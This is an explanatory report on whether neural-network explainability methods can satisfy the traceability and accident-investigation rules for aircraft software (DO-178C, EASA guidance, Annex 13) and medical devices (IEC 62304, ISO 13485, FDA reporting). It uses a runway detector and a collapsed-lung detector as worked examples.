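# Can explainability methods for neural networks meet the traceability standards of medical devices and aircraft systems?

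## What do traceability and explanation mean for a neural network?

Regulators expect the makers of aircraft systems and medical devices to keep their products traceable. Roughly, this means that someone with the maker's records can follow a path from what the product is supposed to do to the part that does it, and work back from a failure to its source. A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples instead of instructions a programmer wrote, which makes some of those paths hard to follow. Explainability methods are techniques for making such a program's behaviour understandable to people. Whether they can restore these paths depends on what "trace" and "explanation" mean, and engineers, regulators and philosophers use both words in several senses.

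### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. In an image network, the inputs are pixel values and the output might be a score between 0 and 1. Large networks have millions of weights, and a person who opens the file that stores them sees only a very long list of numbers.

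For supervised training, engineers collect inputs and label each with the right answer. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018), for example, used 13,292 X-rays that radiologists had annotated, 3,107 of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The engineers also choose the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and a loss function, which turns the gap between the network's answer and the label into a single number. The software then repeatedly runs images through the network, computes the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction, so nobody picks the individual weights. If f(x; w) is the output for input x with weights w, and y is the label, training searches for values of w that make the average of loss(f(x; w), y) small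 over the training examples. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that training produces a set of memory values, while the code around them stays as the engineer wrote it.

Engineers usually repeat this loop many times, changing the architecture or the settings after each disappointing result, before a final test on images they have held back. Then they freeze the weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this offline learning in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a model "locked" if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, contrasts locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which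 keep changing after sale.

A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same image because it applies the same arithmetic to the same pixels and weights. Outputs can vary if an engineer leaves on training techniques that deliberately add randomness, and different hardware may round numbers differently. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists non-determinism among the obstacles to verifying networks. For a frozen network, the greater obstacle is usually a lack of predictability, which EASA defines separately from determinism. Nobody can forecast the output for a new image without running the network. Determinism is still very useful to an investigator, because an engineer with the original image, weights and software can normally reproduce the failure, although reproducing it does not reveal why it happened.

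### Three kinds of trace in an altitude alert

In a hypothetical altitude alert written in ordinary code, requirement REQ_123 is that an alarm shall sound when the aircraft descends below the altitude the crew has selected. The crew selects 3,000 feet and the aircraft descends to 2,950, but no alarm sounds because a line of code wrongly subtracts 100 feet from the selected altitude before comparing it with the aircraft's altitude.

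**Requirements traceability** means recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the design, code and tests that carry it out. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the usual link in code as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. Engineers mostly write these comments by hand. Code without a number may be unnecessary or may add behaviour that nobody asked for, and a number that appears nowhere in the code suggests that somebody forgot a requirement. In the altitude alert, an investigator can trace the silent alarm to REQ_123 and then use the comment to find the few lines that implement it. The comment doesn't show that those lines are correct, since the faulty subtraction had the right number above it.

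**Provenance** is the record of what produced the version in use. For the alert, this means the source code version, the compiler and the compiler's settings. It might show that the subtraction was introduced in version 4.2 and that forty other aircraft run the same version.

A **causal trace** is an account, supported by evidence, of which condition or design fault produced a particular failure. Here the engineers run the program on the ground with both altitudes from the flight recorder, and the alarm does not sound. They delete the subtraction and replay the same numbers, and the alarm sounds. Once they have checked that the loudspeaker worked on the day, they can conclude that the subtraction caused the failure. Their evidence came from changing one thing and observing the result. The comment only shortened the search, and the version record ensured that they were testing the right program.

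Because "traceability" covers all of these meanings, a claim of traceability can be true and still give an investigator no useful evidence. EASA's glossary defines traceability of data as the ability to follow a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making, which is closest to provenance. A maker could fully meet this definition without knowing why the alarm did not sound.

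### The same questions for a runway detector

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) present images and networks for a camera system that would help an aircraft land. The system's first stage draws a box around the runway, the second finds key points inside the box, such as the runway's corners, and the third calculates the aircraft's position from those points. They train networks for the first stage only. They also define an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a model is meant to work. Theirs covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within 3 degrees to either side, in good weather.

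Suppose the system gives a wrong position on one approach. The relevant requirement might be to "detect every runway for which the aircraft is inside the approach cone". Each labelled runway in the training images has a flag that records whether the aircraft is inside that cone, so engineers can trace the requirement to those images. They can't trace it to individual weights, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't assign any of them to a requirement.

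Provenance is much easier to establish, at least in principle. Aravantinos and Diehl list what a maker must keep to identify one specific trained network: the training data, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which includes the loss function, the learning rate, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. (The seeds matter because training typically starts from random weights, so a different seed gives a different network.) Bougacha and colleagues used about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators, and a scenario file records the position, airport and time behind each view. But their labels also depend on runway coordinates that they corrected with the help of another network, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures. A systematic error in that network could pass into the labels and from there into the detector. Commercial developers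 may publish far less. According to *LARD* (2023), which introduced the first version of the collection, the company Daedalean worked on this task with the American and European authorities but disclosed neither its networks nor its training data.

For the causal trace, the three stages give an investigator a place to start. If logs show that the box and the corners were right, the fault lies in the position calculation, which can be ordinary code, and the case resembles the altitude alert. If the network missed the runway, there is no line of code to correct, and the investigator needs other evidence, such as a training experiment. Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with identical settings except for the training targets, which included runways seen from just outside the approach cone for one detector but not for the other. The test images contained 8,178 such runways. The detector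 trained on similar cases found 7,808 of them, and the other found 4,632. The choice of targets is very probably the reason for so large a gap, even though the comparison rests on one detector of each kind. This accounts for the difference in detection rates but does not establish why a detector missed one particular runway in one particular frame.

### The same questions for a collapsed-lung detector

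A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* cites American guidance that clinicians should be told about it within minutes. A network that finds likely cases could move them to the front of a radiologist's queue.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, which shows up on later X-rays. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) examined how these tubes affect detectors, using 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. A tube was visible in 507 of the 677 images with a collapse on one side, compared with 293 of the 2,302 images with no collapse. A detector that responds to tubes can therefore perform reasonably well on average while missing untreated patients, who most need detection.

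The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An intermediate version scored 0.767 on collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.601 on those without. The final version, for which annotators outlined the collapse in every positive training image, scored 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern for CheXNet, a well-known public network, which performed poorly on collapsed lungs without tubes.

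Suppose now that the final version misses a small collapse in a patient who has no tube. The requirement to flag X-rays that show a collapsed lung can again be traced to the labels but no further. The quality of that link varies. CheXNet's positive labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports, whereas an outline marks the collapse itself. Rueckel and colleagues document provenance by tabulating the training data behind each version, such as 112,120 images for CheXNet and 75,067 for their own final detector.

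The cause of the miss is harder to establish. The missing tube is an obvious possible cause, but these detectors also struggle with small collapses, and figures for groups of patients can't show which explains the miss for this patient. They also don't show which design choice would have prevented it, because the final version gained both images from new clinics and more outlines. An engineer could test the tube's role with the counterpart of deleting the subtraction, which is to add a tube to the X-ray, leave the rest of the image unchanged and see whether the score rises.

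### Explanation and interpretation

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, draws a distinction that fits these cases well. To explain a model is to gain a causal understanding of how it produces a certain output from a certain input. To interpret it is to offer an equation or a text through which people experience a meaning. Landgrebe would measure the power of an interpretation by how far people with a similar background agree on that meaning, which is a fact about the people. Twenty radiologists could agree on what a picture of a network's activity "means" and all be wrong about the network. (Landgrebe also holds that deep networks cannot be explained at all, but the distinction does not depend on that.)

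Other sources use the term "explainability" more loosely. Beaudouin and colleagues treat it as a synonym for interpretability. The FDA's glossary separates the two, defining explainability in terms of a system's mechanisms and interpretability in terms of what its output means for the system's purpose. EASA defines explainability as providing "understandable" and "reliable" information on how an application produces its results, which combines a requirement about the reader with one about the model. EASA also distinguishes between audiences. Pilots and controllers need explanations that suit the current operation, while engineers, authorities and accident investigators need "post-operations explainability", which includes causal relationships between the model's input and output. An explanation for this second group has to be a causal account, and it is best to reserve the word "explanation"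 for such accounts.

Explanations also differ in scope and origin. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the detector missed the runway in a particular frame. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as which image features it generally uses to find runways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training, often one that approximates the network with something simpler. The alternative is to build all or part of the model so that people can read it, for instance as rules close to ordinary language. It is useful to distinguish local from post-hoc explanations, although Beaudouin and colleagues write that local explainability is also known as post-hoc explainability. A picture of what one neuron responds to across thousands of images is post hoc but not local, and a short set of readable rules can explain a single decision without a post-hoc method.

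A post-hoc explanation never matches the model completely, and faithfulness is how well the two correspond. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a second program that learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying a model's decisions. Its output may be entirely convincing even though nothing ties it to what the model computed. If such a program were attached to the collapsed-lung detector, it might describe a thin line at the edge of the lung, as a radiologist would, when the score had come from the tube. Engineers would then look for the problem in the wrong place. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

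Measuring faithfulness is an unsolved problem. Researchers cannot compare an explanation with the model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can change with the task and the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes that a check must at least be able to refute the explanation. Both works concern language models, but the principle applies easily to image detectors. If the explanation is "The detector responded to the tube", the score should drop when an engineer erases the tube from the image. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the explanation has passed a test that could have refuted it; if it falls only to 0.85, the tube had at most a small effect on the score. Jacovi and Goldberg and the 2026 paper both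 hold that faithfulness comes in degrees.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one output may not trace a failure to its cause. In the altitude alert, the line that silenced the alarm was also the design fault. In a neural network, what triggers an output can be separate from the underlying fault. For example, a tube in an image may raise the score because of a pattern in training data collected years earlier. An investigator needs to identify both, as well as the requirement that the behaviour broke. Explainability methods should therefore be judged by whether, after a failure, they can connect the faulty behaviour to a requirement, establish which data, settings and software produced the model, or show by evidence which condition or design fault caused the failure. A method that does one of these has not necessarily done the others.

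## What do aviation rules require to be traced?

The documents that govern aircraft software differ in legal force. EU regulations bind everyone they address. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that an authority has agreed will satisfy a binding rule, but a manufacturer may propose another that satisfies it equally well. Concept papers, roadmaps and proposals bind nobody, although an authority can turn their contents into conditions for a particular product. Most detailed requirements to trace software come from acceptable means of compliance, while the duty to find out why an aircraft crashed comes from binding law.

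The central software standard is DO-178C (ED-12C in its European edition), which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish jointly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares American and European policy on machine learning from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies. It describes DO-178C as the means of compliance that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept for airborne software.

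### How a hazard sets the assurance level

Before anyone writes software requirements, engineers have to work out what a failure would do. ARP4761A, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, describes how. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate the effect of each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. They then look for possible causes, often with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down into the component failures that could produce it.

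ARP4754B, the companion guideline on developing aircraft and systems, uses these ratings to assign each system or component an assurance level from A (failure may be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). The level determines how strictly the maker must develop it. Engineers also break the requirements for the whole aircraft down into requirements for its systems, and then for individual pieces of software and hardware, and record the link at each step. They have to check that the requirements themselves are correct and complete, because a design can be traced perfectly to a requirement that is wrong.

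Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break, but they have no comparable way to estimate how likely a programmer is to subtract 100 feet by mistake. The guidelines therefore call for more checking where a design error would do more harm, rather than assigning such errors a probability. Trace links are part of that checking. They are mainly meant to expose mistakes before the aircraft enters service, though they also help accident investigators.

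### From system requirement to object code

DO-178C applies once engineers have assigned requirements to software. For the altitude alert, the system requirement might be to warn the crew when the aircraft descends below the selected altitude. REQ_123 would be a high-level software requirement derived from it. Engineers then develop low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. One might be "compare the two altitudes ten times a second and switch on the alarm output if the aircraft's altitude is lower". The programmer then writes source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the processor runs.

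The maker must keep trace data in both directions between system requirements and high-level requirements, between high-level and low-level requirements, and between low-level requirements and source code. The trace data must also link requirements to test cases, test cases to test procedures, and test procedures to results. The standard treats the step from source code to object code separately. For level A software, the maker must also verify any instructions the compiler adds that correspond to no line of source code.

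These links require more than a code comment with the right requirement number. A reviewer has to compare the faulty line with its low-level requirement, which does not include the 100 feet. A tester has to derive a test from REQ_123, and if the test used the same two altitudes as the failure, the alarm would stay silent. Either check should reveal the error.

DO-178C also has a demand that works from the code upwards. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Suppose the alarm sounds only if the aircraft is too low and the crew has not muted it. Under statement coverage, every statement must run at least once, and a single test with both conditions true is enough to run the alarm line. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the whole decision comes out false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs evidence that each condition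 can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the altitude condition false, and only the mute condition false. If some code never runs in any of these tests, the maker has missed a test, missed a requirement or included code that nobody asked for. (On a neural network the measure loses its value, since, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can give full coverage.)

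The duties rise steeply with the assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | Trace links | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for level B, plus a check on object code that the compiler adds | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | System requirements to source code and tests | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | System requirements to source code and tests | Statement |
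| D | Minor | 26 | System requirements to high-level requirements and their tests | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None | None |

At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 2 of the 26 at level D. A level D program can also comply without linking any requirement to a line of code. This matters for neural networks because the first approvals are for low levels.

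From level D upwards, DO-178C requires the maker to record the software's provenance. The maker must keep an index of the exact source and object code in each release, and another of the compiler and other tools used to build it, so that engineers can rebuild the same program years later. The maker must also record problems and how it resolved them. DO-178C does not specify how to establish the cause of an accident.

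### What a safety investigation has to establish

That duty comes from two texts in particular. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation contains the investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. These standards apply to states, which must notify ICAO if their own practice differs. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 is directly binding law in the European Union and requires every member state to have an independent safety investigation authority. Under both texts, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. EASA's concept paper on machine learning likewise considers only these official safety investigations, not judicial or internal ones.

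Investigators aim to prevent accidents, so they look for things that somebody can change. Annex 13 defines contributing factors as actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The engineers applied this counterfactual test when they deleted the subtraction and heard the alarm sound. The same test could work on a neural network. If a runway detector misses runways in low sunlight, and retraining it with more low-sun images fixes the problem, then the shortage of such images is a good candidate for a contributing factor. Investigators can reach that finding without examining the network's weights.

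Neither text sets a standard for explaining software. Under Annex 13, investigators are to determine causes or contributing factors "if possible", so a report can legitimately end with a probable cause or with none. This allows for a neural network failure that nobody can fully explain, but investigators who don't know what to change have a weaker basis for a safety recommendation.

The EU regulation gives investigators free access to relevant information held by the manufacturer and the holder of the design approval. Under Annex 13, the state responsible for the aircraft's design may send a representative with advisers, who often include the manufacturer's engineers. Investigators would need these engineers' help with a neural network, because the manufacturer may be the only organisation with the weights, the training data and the software to run the network.

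Part 21, the EU's binding rules on approving aircraft designs, also requires the holder of a design approval to investigate the reason for any design deficiency behind a reported occurrence and send its findings to the authority. But rights of access and duties to investigate only help if someone has kept the trained network and the aircraft has recorded the network's inputs.

### What EASA adds for neural networks

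In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee writing a new standard for machine learning says the difficulty with the existing rules is that the low-level design a machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but partly blames a lack of determinism, arguing that networks violate the assumption that the same input gives the same output. That part of the argument is wrong for a frozen network, which normally repeats its outputs. The difficulty is that there is no low-level requirement from which a person could have derived a particular weight.

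EASA's fullest published answer is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). EASA calls its contents a first set of usable objectives, not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Each objective is worded as something an applicant "should" do, and many come with an "anticipated" means of compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items.

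EASA can still make the objectives binding through a special condition, which applicants must satisfy only on the projects to which EASA applies it. The agency's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, stated that the existing certification specifications had no adequate provisions on explainability. It therefore asked applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, from December 2021.

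Much of the concept paper concerns learning assurance, the planned steps meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. As part of this, EASA expects a maker to document the whole path from raw data through training runs to the installed model. These records show which network and training data to examine, as the version history did for the altitude alert, but somebody still has to find the cause of an anomaly by analysis or experiment. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that such records let engineers and auditors identify root causes.

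EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inside of a complex network transparent enough, and its explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, are meant to help. The applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, including safety investigators, with their roles and expected expertise (EXP-01), and describes what each group needs (EXP-02). The anticipated means of compliance gives three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours. All three help a developer check a network before approval, but none covers why the system failed on a particular occasion, which is what investigators usually ask.

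EXP-03 asks the applicant to identify and document explanation methods that satisfy those needs. EASA prescribes none. It refers to examples in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a joint report with the company mentioned earlier in connection with runway detection. For understanding a network as a whole, the examples are:

- filter visualisations, which picture the patterns that parts of an image network respond to
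- generative methods, which create images for the same purpose
- maximally activating inputs, which are the images that produce the strongest response

The examples for a single output are local approximation (fitting a simpler model around one case), activation visualisations (showing how parts of the network responded to that case) and saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input picture, with colours that show how much each area counted towards the output.

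EASA commits only weakly to these methods. It calls the material "illustrative at this point in time" and notes that it applies particularly to computer vision. It expects research to produce better techniques, which may allow it to write further objectives. EXP-03 also sets no minimum for faithfulness, so an applicant could document a method that produces convincing but unfaithful pictures and still meet the wording of the objective, although an authority might well ask for more. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when full insight into a model is not possible.

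The next five objectives concern monitoring. The system should indicate its confidence in each output (EXP-04) and check whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain (EXP-05). It should also check whether its outputs stay within their performance limits (EXP-06) and whether confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). EXP-08 adds the results of these checks to the data to be recorded. These results could save an investigator a good deal of time, although they don't explain the outputs. If the runway detector failed outside its domain, the investigator would ask why the crew or the aircraft was still relying on it, but if it failed within its domain, the investigator would mainly suspect a fault in the network or its training.

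### What would the recorder hold after an accident?

EXP-09 calls for a means to record, and later retrieve, the operational data "necessary to explain" how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data: the operator monitors day-to-day safety, the applicant watches for problems such as gradual changes in the inputs, and investigators reconstruct accidents. Only the data for accident investigation needs crash-protected storage.

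For day-to-day monitoring, the records should show the nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour, along with the inputs and outputs around it. The accident provisions are in two anticipated means of compliance. The first, MOC EXP-09-4, asks for enough information to:

- reconstruct the sequence of inputs to and outputs from the system accurately
- identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user deteriorated, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation
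- identify any unexpected behaviour of the system that is relevant to explaining the accident

Under MOC EXP-09-5, an airborne system should have a crashworthy memory on board that keeps its data for long periods without power. Investigators should have ways to find the memory, recover its data if it is damaged, and convert the data into a form that people can analyse.

Neither provision expressly requires an account of the network's internal computation. The wording about unexpected behaviour comes closest, but it requires only enough data to identify the behaviour, not an explanation of it. Suppose the runway system from the previous section gives a wrong position and the aircraft lands short. Recordings that satisfy MOC EXP-09-4 would contain the camera images, the calculated positions and any relevant exchanges with the crew. They might show that the positions began to drift eight seconds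 before touchdown. They would not have to include the box around the runway, the key points inside it or the activity of any neuron, because these are all internal to the system.

This omission is less serious than it looks, because engineers with the recorded images and the exact weights and software can normally recompute the box, the key points and the value of every neuron. They can also change an image and run the network again, which a flight recorder cannot do. But replay depends on the quality of the recording, since heavily compressed video differs from the input the network received, and a small difference might keep the failure from recurring. EASA asks for an accurate reconstruction without specifying a resolution or frame rate. A strict authority could read the general wording of EXP-09 as covering internal values where replay is impossible, for instance because the system deliberately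 uses randomness.

So the recording provisions support a causal trace well, provided that the maker also keeps the provenance records. They supply the material for an experiment but do not guarantee that anyone can explain the result.

### Where do the new rules stand?

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the aircrew, air traffic and aerodrome regulations among those it intends to amend.

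The proposal seems to favour records of provenance and monitoring. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to detect deviations and "maintain traceable records to support oversight, investigations, and continuous safety improvement". They would also have to make their data traceable and introduce new model versions through controlled, documented changes, and models could not learn during operation. The agency's comments on explainability stressed what operators need in order to understand a system's limits and intervene. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on the drone-regulation site 120magl, likewise places operational explainability among the specifications for human-centred design. It adds that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

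The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, a requirement to understand the processing would exclude most deep networks. What EASA describes is much closer to a requirement to track inputs, versions and outputs, which most of them could meet.

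EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation (Level 3) and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of Issue 03's opening chapters, reports that EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The reasoning is that if nobody can trace an output to a requirement, the maker can at least show that the output occurred under conditions for which it had declared and tested the system. This is a sensible way to limit risk but a weak substitute for a trace, because an investigator may learn that a failure should not have happened without learning which part of the design allowed it.

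The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The responsible working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. After publication, the authorities must still recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance.

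The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, up to level C. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers assess as a single unit. Human-written requirements are traced to this unit in the usual way, but the trace in effect stops at its boundary. Inside the unit, the draft relies on requirements for the data, control of the training process and measured performance instead of links to individual lines of code. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the maker must show that the trained model still performs as it should on the aircraft's own hardware and software.

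The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy and creates no new certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its principles, which include working within existing processes, starting with less critical uses and separating "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" ones, which do. They write that makers seeking certification will have to trace an AI system's decisions back to requirements and show that those decisions can be "understood or overseen by humans". The "or" matters because a pilot can oversee a recommendation without knowing how the network produced it.

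For now, the FAA settles new questions project by project through issue papers, as it did for a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising levels. It has told industry that it worries about ED-324's emphasis on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished model. Applicants can expect to write requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data, and to provide evidence for each. This would link each requirement directly to a measurement of the network, though still not to any part inside it.

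### Which trace does each document demand?

Aviation rules place more demands on some of the three kinds of trace than on others. The requirements to trace causes and the discussions of explanation methods appear in different documents.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Requirements traceability | Provenance | Causal trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C/ED-12C | Accepted means of compliance | Yes, to source code at levels A to C | Yes | No |
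| ARP4754B | Industry guideline | Yes, from aircraft to software and hardware items | Yes, through control of versions | No |
| ARP4761A | Industry guideline | Supplies safety requirements | No | Possible causes only, before any failure |
| Part 21 | Binding EU law | Through the means of compliance | Through the means of compliance | Yes, for reported design deficiencies |
| Annex 13 | International standards for states | No | No | Yes, if possible |
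| Regulation 996/2010 | Binding EU law | No | Access to existing records | Yes |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Guidance, unless EASA applies it to a project | To the learned component as a whole | Yes | Supporting data, with no set method |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Through assurance of the learned component | Yes | Records to support investigations |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Operating conditions as a partial substitute | Yes | Explanations for investigators, with no set method |
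| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | To the machine learning constituent | Yes | Not its subject |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Yes, with evidence about the finished model | Case by case | No |

A maker who follows Issue 02 closely could give investigators an exact copy of the network, its training history and the inputs from the accident flight. The maker would also have documented explanation methods, but Issue 02 does not require proof that any of them can identify a contributing factor as Annex 13 defines it.

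## What do medical device rules require to be traced?

When a medical device harms a patient, the manufacturer usually investigates and regulators mainly check its work, whereas a public authority investigates aircraft accidents. Device rules in the United States and the European Union are therefore more explicit about the duty to look for a cause than the aviation software standards are, but they largely leave the manufacturer to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

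These documents also differ in legal force. ISO 14971, on risk management, and IEC 62304, on software development, are voluntary standards that the FDA recognises, so a maker can cite them when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, made ISO 13485, on quality management, part of US law. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding, and makers commonly follow the same three standards to show that they comply with it.

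Device regulators also often use "traceability" to mean the ability to follow a product through the supply chain, for example to recall a faulty batch of pacemakers. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), an FAQ on AI devices from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of representatives of the EU member states, distinguishes "traceability of device movement and lifecycle" from "traceability of system functioning and performance". A product's unique identifier supports the first kind. It can help an investigator establish which product a hospital was using, but it can't connect a missed finding on an X-ray to a requirement.

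### From hazard to test

Under ISO 14971, the maker begins with possible harm. For example, the collapsed-lung detector might give a collapsed lung a low score, so the X-ray stays at the back of the queue and the radiologist reads it hours too late. The maker estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds a risk control, such as a one-hour limit on how long any X-ray can wait. The risk management file must link each hazard to its risk analysis and evaluation, to the implementation and verification of any controls, and to the assessment of the remaining risk.

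IEC 62304 extends these links into the software. Its 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, has three safety classes. Software is in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the possible injury is not serious, and in class A if it creates no unacceptable risk. Engineers consider controls outside the software when they assign a class, so a radiologist's prompt review of every X-ray could lower the detector's class.

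In every class, the maker must plan for traceability between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and the risk controls built into the software. In classes B and C, it must also document, as appropriate, a chain from each hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific software cause, the risk control and the verification of that control. For the altitude alert, the specific cause might be a wrong altitude in the comparison. For the detector, a maker might write "misses small collapses in patients without a tube", but this describes a behaviour and identifies nothing inside the network. The chain also contains only causes that somebody thought of before the failure.

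IEC 62304 does not explicitly require links to individual lines of source code, which DO-178C requires at its higher levels, and it sets no target for structural coverage. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) comes closer to DO-178C by recommending an analysis to verify that all code is linked to specifications and test procedures. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another approach.

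For provenance, IEC 62304 requires the maker to record the version of every item that makes up the software. Its category "software of unknown provenance" covers components without adequate development records, as well as generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device. A network that a maker downloads from a public collection and then trains further would probably fall into this category, and the maker would then have to identify the network and its version and specify what it needs the network to do. But the standard has no specific rules for training data or learned weights, so a maker has to work out for itself that both belong under version control.

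ISO 13485 covers the whole design process. The maker writes down design inputs (what the device must do), produces design outputs (such as drawings and code) and documents how it will trace the outputs back to the inputs. It then verifies that the outputs meet the inputs and validates that the device works for its intended use. In the United States, these design controls apply to all medium- and high-risk devices and to any low-risk device that software automates. A neural network's weights would be a design output, and an input might be "find at least 85% of collapsed lungs". The maker can link the two with a test result for the whole network.

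### What must the maker find out after harm?

In the US, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report once it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Some urgent cases must be reported within five working days. Hospitals must separately report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

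The manufacturer need not know the cause before it reports, but section 803.50 makes it responsible for "conducting an investigation of each event and evaluating the cause of the event". It must provide any information it can obtain by "analysis, testing, or other evaluation of the device". For a frozen network, this plausibly includes running the patient's X-ray through the same version again. If the information is incomplete, the manufacturer must explain why and describe what it did to obtain the missing information.

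US makers must also take corrective and preventive action, now under ISO 13485. They must "take action to eliminate the cause of nonconformities" and have a procedure for "determining the causes". "Determining" sounds stricter than "investigating the cause", the wording in the FDA's earlier regulation, but ISO 13485 requires only action proportionate to the effects of the problem. IEC 62304's clause on resolving software problems requires makers to "investigate the problem and if possible identify the causes". Annex 13 includes the same "if possible" qualification for aircraft accidents.

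A "nonconformity" is a failure to meet a requirement, which makes the term hard to apply to a neural network's individual errors. If the requirement is to find 85% of collapsed lungs, missing one patient does not breach it, however serious the consequences. The maker might not look for causes until it notices that the detector finds far fewer collapses in patients without tubes. Part 803 partly closes this gap, because the maker must investigate if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

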